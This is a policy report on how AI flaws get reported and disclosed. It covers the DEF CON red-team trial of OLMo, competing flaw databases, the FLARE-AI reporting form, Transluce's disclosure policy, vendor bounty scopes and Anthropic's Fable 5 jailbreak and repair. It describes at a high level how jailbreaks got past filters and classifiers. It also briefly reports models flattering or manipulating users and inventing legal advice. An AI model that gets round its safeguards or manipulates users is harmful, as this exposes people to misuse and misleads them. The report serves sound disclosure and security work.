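AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, a web page by the process's original author, described the process as untested and as the minimum change needed to reuse CVE for machine learning. A trial followed in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate filter. They filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

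The organisers deliberately wrote a card that no model could satisfy, and they paid for evidence that OLMo violated it. According to McGregor and colleagues, the judges asked whether a reported flaw was significant, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the card. The platform logged every prompt and output, so participants couldn't hide failed attempts.

The judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review. Many contained only one example of an already known failure. In ordinary hacking, one working exploit is proof, and participants were annoyed that one example wasn't enough here. During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 payment for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then began submitting single jailbreaks in quantity, and the judges stopped paying for them by the end of the day.

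One security engineer began with single jailbreaks, objected when the judges rejected them, and eventually learned to demonstrate general failures. The engineer earned $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would have given up without the early $50 payments.

It was also hard to tell what people were testing. When WildGuard caught a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier than a fixed refusal would have. Participants didn't know this, and many of their reports partly reflected how the organisers had connected the two programs. The judges also had to decide which outputs were harmful, though the answer could depend on the user's purpose or the law of the country. They were lucky to have legal experts on hand, but a company receiving reports about medicine, chemistry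 and a dozen national cultures would need many more specialists.

Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The model card's broad claims seemed to cover this use, although other documentation that participants hadn't seen ruled it out. The organisers added a disclaimer to the card. McGregor and colleagues think this makes a repeat of the court-brief cases much less likely among responsible users. That seems optimistic, since lawyers who don't check citations probably don't read model cards. The disclaimer is more useful to a company deciding whether to build a legal product on OLMo.

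The trial is decent evidence that security testers can learn to write statistical reports, at least with experts in the room. The organisers doubted it would have worked without that help. The trial is weaker evidence for the rest of the process. Most participants tried to get past the filter, so reports of bias were hardly tested. Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to settle disputes, but the developer and its safety partner staffed the judging panel, while volunteers helped participants argue their side.

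### One catalogue or several

An organiser of the first two of these DEF CON events argued in *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* that the field pays too much attention to testing before release. In this view, a company shows that its software is secure by doing its best before release and then responding well to its mistakes, with CVE as the model. Outsiders can judge that response only if the mistakes are publicly recorded, and people disagree about which record to use.

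Several records of AI flaws already exist. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of events in which AI systems caused harm, such as the invented court citations. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) assesses open-source models and accepts reports of weaknesses that haven't yet hurt anyone. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems and takes reports of incidents. The same jailbreak could plausibly appear in all three, as an event, a weakness and a technique, with nothing linking the entries.

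Cattell and colleagues criticise AVID and the AI Incident Database because they don't coordinate disclosure or let vendors respond to entries. They propose a new catalogue, Common Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE but tied to each system's card. Critics could object that the field has no agreed list of AI harms to organise such a catalogue. Cattell and colleagues point out that CVE started in 1999 without its current systems for naming products, classifying weaknesses and scoring severity, which were formalised years later.

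The Software Engineering Institute has moved towards using the existing vulnerability-disclosure system for AI flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reported that the institute set up an AI security incident response team in 2023. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that CERT can issue CVE numbers and its own vulnerability notes for these flaws. She wants AI researchers to enter the security field, learn what they can and change what needs changing.

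CVE has the stronger case for recording attacks, because defenders' tools already read CVE numbers and a new catalogue would take years to gain the same reach. But those tools would do little with an entry recording that a chatbot gives bad legal advice, because an administrator has no patch to apply. CERT's notes partly solve this, since they can describe problems that fall outside CVE, as they did for Cylance. But CERT is a security organisation, and recording bias would need people who know how to measure it.

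### A single form for many recipients

A tester who has found a flaw in several companies' models needs to report it before this argument is settled. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest, for ATLAS, had 53. The forms categorised flaws and harms differently, so a tester couldn't simply copy answers from one to another. Many AI researchers didn't know some of the systems existed.

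Long forms didn't always collect what recipients needed. Developers told the team that to reproduce a flaw, they want to know the model's version, which product the tester used to access it, and the tester's location. Most forms collected only the model's name. Recipients also wanted to know whether the tester had already disclosed the flaw publicly, but only CERT and Google asked.

Eight of the 12 systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations. But the study found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both. The tester therefore has to notify each company.

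The team built FLARE-AI to take over that work. The tester first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can itself be a crime, so if the tester answers yes to the last question, FLARE-AI stops the normal submission and gives guidance on contacting the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required, but testers can fill in up to 30.

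The tool then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients, who may include developers, government agencies, databases and CERT. The tester can send the report to any of them or download it. FLARE-AI provides some of the infrastructure for the coordination centre that researchers proposed in 2025, but it doesn't assess reports or negotiate embargoes. CERT's staff review the reports they receive and arrange disclosure where they think it necessary.

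FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, so testers don't have to work out the definitions. That leaves the recipients to decide whether a biased or rude answer deserves their time. If the form makes reporting much easier, they may get many more such reports.

Nobody has yet measured whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up fixes. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the confusing parts, but that only shows that people could use the form. Longpre and colleagues warn that a collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not keeping the reports on a central server, but every recipient still gets a copy, so a leak remains possible.

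### Different notice for different flaws

All flaws can go through one form without everyone having to keep them secret for the same length of time. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, treats the form and the length of secrecy as separate questions in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026.

Transluce reserves something close to traditional disclosure for what it calls security vulnerabilities. These must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, give malicious people meaningful help in causing near-term harm, and have a specific fix the developer could feasibly make. The category includes ordinary security bugs and a small minority of safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce will generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days, unless both agree to wait longer while the developer works on a fix. It may also warn other companies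 whose systems could share the weakness.

The condition about a fix would seem to exclude a universal jailbreak that nobody knows how to stop, although such a jailbreak is more dangerous than one a developer can patch. Transluce handles this with an exception that lets it withhold details likely to do more harm than good, especially for open-weight models, whose makers can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

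Most of what Transluce finds belongs to its other category, behavioural flaws, such as flattering users, manipulating them or responding badly to someone in a mental-health crisis. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer about these flaws before publishing. It considers whether a practical fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the notice period, and whether secrecy would protect the public in the meantime. An attacker gains little from reading that a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, but a parent could use the information to choose a different product.

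Transluce may also give no advance notice to a developer that offers researchers no safe harbor or has repeatedly retaliated against them.

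## The case that the norms do not fit, and the evidence

Transluce is willing to publish some findings without notice, which reflects a wider doubt about embargoes. Waiting protects people only if somebody uses the time to make a fix and the fix reaches the people at risk. Sceptics think much of AI fails to meet one or both of these conditions.

### Why disclosure works for software

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, make the general argument that publishing a discovery helps both people who want to misuse it and people who want to guard against misuse. Which group gains more depends partly on whether attackers would have found it anyway, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to spread that defence.

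A programmer can usually fix an ordinary software bug by changing some code, and the corrected program costs almost nothing to copy. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that people debating openness in AI took their conclusions from software, where disclosure often favours defence, and that they cannot assume the same of AI research. If someone publishes a method for imitating a person's voice, a bank can stop accepting voices as identification, but no similar fix protects a grandparent who gets a call from a convincing fake.

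Their paper is about publishing research, whereas a jailbreak report concerns a particular product whose maker may be able to change it. The argument therefore applies to such reports only where the maker can't fix the flaw or can't deliver the fix.

*Securing AI* (2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives technical reasons why disclosure norms may not fit AI. Patches for machine-learning systems often fix only part of the problem, and they can be expensive or reduce the system's performance. Vendors may be unable or unwilling to apply them, which leaves users in roughly the position of people still running Windows XP after Microsoft stopped supporting it. Many systems also adapt to each user, so a flaw in one copy may not exist in another.

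CSET did not conclude that researchers should stop disclosing vulnerabilities. It expected responsibility to move from vendors to users, and wanted reports to tell users and their security teams how to limit the damage. It also thought attacks on machine learning were brittle and more useful as warnings than as weapons. Later evidence from chatbots counts against that last view. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described two jailbreaks that each worked, with almost identical wording, on at least seven companies' services.

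The sceptical case is stronger if jailbreaks are plentiful. Fixing one of ten bugs in a program makes a real difference. But if there are hundreds of ways past a model's safeguards, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave's figures suggest for some models, blocking one barely hinders an attacker, and keeping one secret protects very little. Reporting a jailbreak is then worthwhile only if the fix also stops similar ones that nobody has reported.

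### What vendors agree to hear about

Many AI vendors behave as though the norms don't fit. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no public channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability at 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

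The figures for particular flaws are based on far fewer policies. Among policies that took a position on jailbreaks, 3 of 11 (27%) put them in scope. For prompt injection it was 10 of 14 (71%), and for model extraction, in which an outsider steals or reconstructs a model, 9 of 10 (90%). If two or three companies changed their policies, the jailbreak figure would change a lot. Still, the gap between jailbreaks and model extraction is large, and the vendor is the main victim when somebody copies its model.

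Vendors were also more willing to accept a flaw described by its result. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data through an AI system put it in scope. Piao and colleagues see some sense in this, because if customer data leaks, the vendor should fix the cause whether the attacker used a database command or a prompt.

Only two vendors gave the sceptics' reason for excluding AI flaws, that they couldn't patch them. One was OpenAI, which wrote that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", though it has since paid for some jailbreaks through its weapons bounties. Eight vendors said the flaws had no demonstrated impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said nobody could reproduce the flaws reliably.

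The exclusions rule out reports of much of what goes wrong in public. Piao and colleagues matched the vendors to 319 reported incidents, of which discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41%. Only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident data come largely from the press and so overrepresent problems that journalists find interesting, but the gap is too wide for this bias to explain fully.

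A company whose policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities may still fix them. The coding company Cursor had such a policy, yet it patched a vulnerability that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code. The survey ended in August 2025, before some of the newer reporting programmes opened.

### Google's reason, and a reply

Google excludes jailbreaks from its bug bounty, even though it has considered the question more than most vendors. It had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports when it launched a dedicated AI programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* listed jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues as out of scope.

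Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* why Google wants "content-based safety concerns" reported through the feedback buttons inside its products. The buttons record the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and then carry out "long-term, model-wide safety training". In policy language that Piao and colleagues quote, Google also objected that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible".

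Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the claim about time. They say some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's feedback tools. One was a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content, which provided no acknowledgement or way to follow up. Another was a form for reporting illegal content, with a warning that Google might not act. Neither had room to explain how a jailbreak worked, as opposed to what the model had said.

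The two sides may be describing different repairs. Retraining a large model so that it stops answering takes a long time, while adjusting a separate filter in front of it can be quick. Google's point about metadata is a good one, and the FLARE-AI team found the same gap in most reporting forms, but a form can ask for the model version. If a fix will take months, the developer has more reason to talk to the person who found the flaw, who may be able to tell whether the new training worked.

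### Fable 5

A case from June 2026 gives some evidence of how fast a developer can repair a hosted model. On June 9, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5 went to everyone, with much heavier safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past those safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

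After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Many security experts thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Moussouris, the bug-bounty pioneer, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On June 14, 54 security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls (Poireault, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, 2026). By the next day, the letter had more than 100 signatories, including people from Adobe and Nvidia (Ortutay, *Cybersecurity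 executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*, 2026).

The signatories conceded that the new models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. They argued that any secure-coding assistant must be able to recognise insecure code, that several other models could do so, and that withdrawing the best tool hurt defenders while their adversaries kept improving. They also asked for an open and scientific process for judging such risks. William Wright, who runs a security firm and didn't sign, thought the government's reaction suggested that the worry about jailbreaks was real, but called a sudden ban the wrong response.

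Anthropic's tests supported the letter's main factual claim. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Amazon and the government also had the report and could run the same comparison.

Anthropic also objected to the principle of recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, it said that applying this standard generally would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. The sceptics start from a similar premise. Anthropic accepts that some jailbreaks will always get through and tries to make the serious ones rare and hard to achieve.

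Anthropic's main tool for blocking harmful requests is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations. It deliberately sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless. Many jailbreaks unlock only requests in this "safety margin", which the model could have answered without much risk. Anthropic put Amazon's finding in that group. Jailbreaks that unlock harmful tasks are more serious, and universal ones are the most serious.

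Anthropic repaired Fable by training a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and a weaker model answers the blocked requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown. The change caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, as Poireault (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

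A developer can change a hosted model quickly, and the change reaches every user without anyone having to install it. PHP's maintainers took longer to write their fix, and attackers were still finding unpatched systems weeks after its release.

The case provides much less evidence about whether such fixes last. The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, and a determined attacker would start changing that technique as soon as it failed. A success rate for variations would help settle the argument between Google and its critics, but Anthropic did not publish one. It also did not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks. If Anthropic's tests of other models were right, the repair prevented little harm and made Fable somewhat worse for legitimate programmers.

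The conditions were also unusual. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on these safeguards before the launch, and its newest product was offline until it satisfied the government. A company that receives an awkward report while its product is still available has less reason to hurry. The case did not test a normal embargo either, because the government stepped in three days after the release.

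### Grading a jailbreak

The dispute over Amazon's finding led Anthropic to begin drafting its severity scale, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow.
- **Breadth:** how many distinct offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much skill and how many attempts an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
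- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

The resulting Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Amazon's finding would score low on capability gain if other models could do the same work. Google (2023) had used a similar test in its bounty rules, which excluded harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already made possible.

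Two of the four scores can change while the jailbreak stays the same. Capability gain falls as other models catch up, so a serious jailbreak may become minor without anybody fixing it. Discoverability rises when someone publishes the method. A developer that grades a report on arrival would therefore need to grade it again before agreeing to publication, and a researcher could reasonably ask for the details to be published once the capability gain has shrunk.

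In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a similar rating. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compared it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. A shared scale would at least let a government and a developer use the same measure when they disagree.

Anthropic launched a reporting programme for Fable's cyber jailbreaks and promised to monitor its key reporting channels around the clock. It also said it would start deploying preliminary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity. The programme's terms are looser than those of Anthropic's weapons bounty, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the difference is better explained by outside pressure than by the severity of the risk. The timing fits their explanation, although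 a leaked weapons jailbreak could also do more lasting damage than one that finds known bugs.

### Four findings compared

The sceptics' objections apply to some AI flaws more than others. The table compares four kinds of finding using four questions. The comparison is original to this report.

| Finding | Is there an owner? | Can the owner fix it? | Does the fix reach users? | Will the secret hold until then? |
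|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak through prompt injection in a hosted assistant | Yes, the company running the assistant | Usually the leak, though rarely the model's underlying weakness | Yes, at once | Probably, if the fix takes days or weeks |
| Jailbreak of one hosted model | Yes, the developer | Often the reported method; variations are uncertain | Yes, at once | Perhaps, though others may find it |
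| Jailbreak that works on several vendors' models | Several, with nobody in charge | Each company separately | At different times | Doubtful, because more people know |
| Flaw in an open-weight model | The maker, who doesn't control the copies | In a new version, or with a filter around the old one | Only if the person running the copy wants it | There may be no date after which publication is safe |

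The data leak is the example closest to an ordinary software flaw. A company may be unable to stop its model from following instructions hidden in an email, but it can close the leak by preventing the assistant from sending files to strangers without asking the user. The main complication is that the company may have built its assistant on somebody else's model. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward relevant reports to the model's maker or tell researchers which model they use.

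For a jailbreak of one hosted model, Fable suggests the first three answers can be good. An embargo makes sense while the developer works on the fix, and the exact prompts may need to stay private longer because they could help an attacker develop a variation faster.

The two jailbreaks in CERT's 2025 note involved several vendors, which CERT notified at different times. It notified most of them on March 6, 50 days before it published the note on April 25. It notified Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, which gave X 17 days. CERT wrote that various companies had changed their services to block the jailbreaks, but its public record included a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the first one a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The record listed the status of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as unknown.

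CERT considered both jailbreaks low in severity on their own, so publishing them at that point was defensible. Publishing a jailbreak that gave reliable help with a chemical weapon would have been reckless. Before the embargo on such a jailbreak ended, a coordinator would need to know which companies had fixed it. The coordinator would also need a plan for any company that never answered, because threatening to publish wouldn't be safe.

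Open-weight models are the hardest case. Plenty of old software also stays in use unpatched, but the owner of an unpatched server is usually a potential victim and has a reason to update. Someone using a downloaded model to plan an attack wants the old version and will keep it.

How well disclosure norms fit a flaw in an open-weight model therefore depends largely on who the flaw harms. If it makes the model leak the data of the company running it, that company will want to know and can add a filter or move to a newer version, so CSET's advice to inform users as well as vendors suits this case well. If the flaw helps the person running the model to harm others, telling users also tells the attackers, and waiting 90 days does not change the copies they already have. Transluce's exception for withholding details is easier to defend in this case than a fixed deadline.

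Even so, keeping a jailbreak secret may not achieve much, because people with a model's weights can often retrain it to stop refusing. Testing for this kind of misuse does the most good before release, while the maker can still change the model or decide not to publish its weights.
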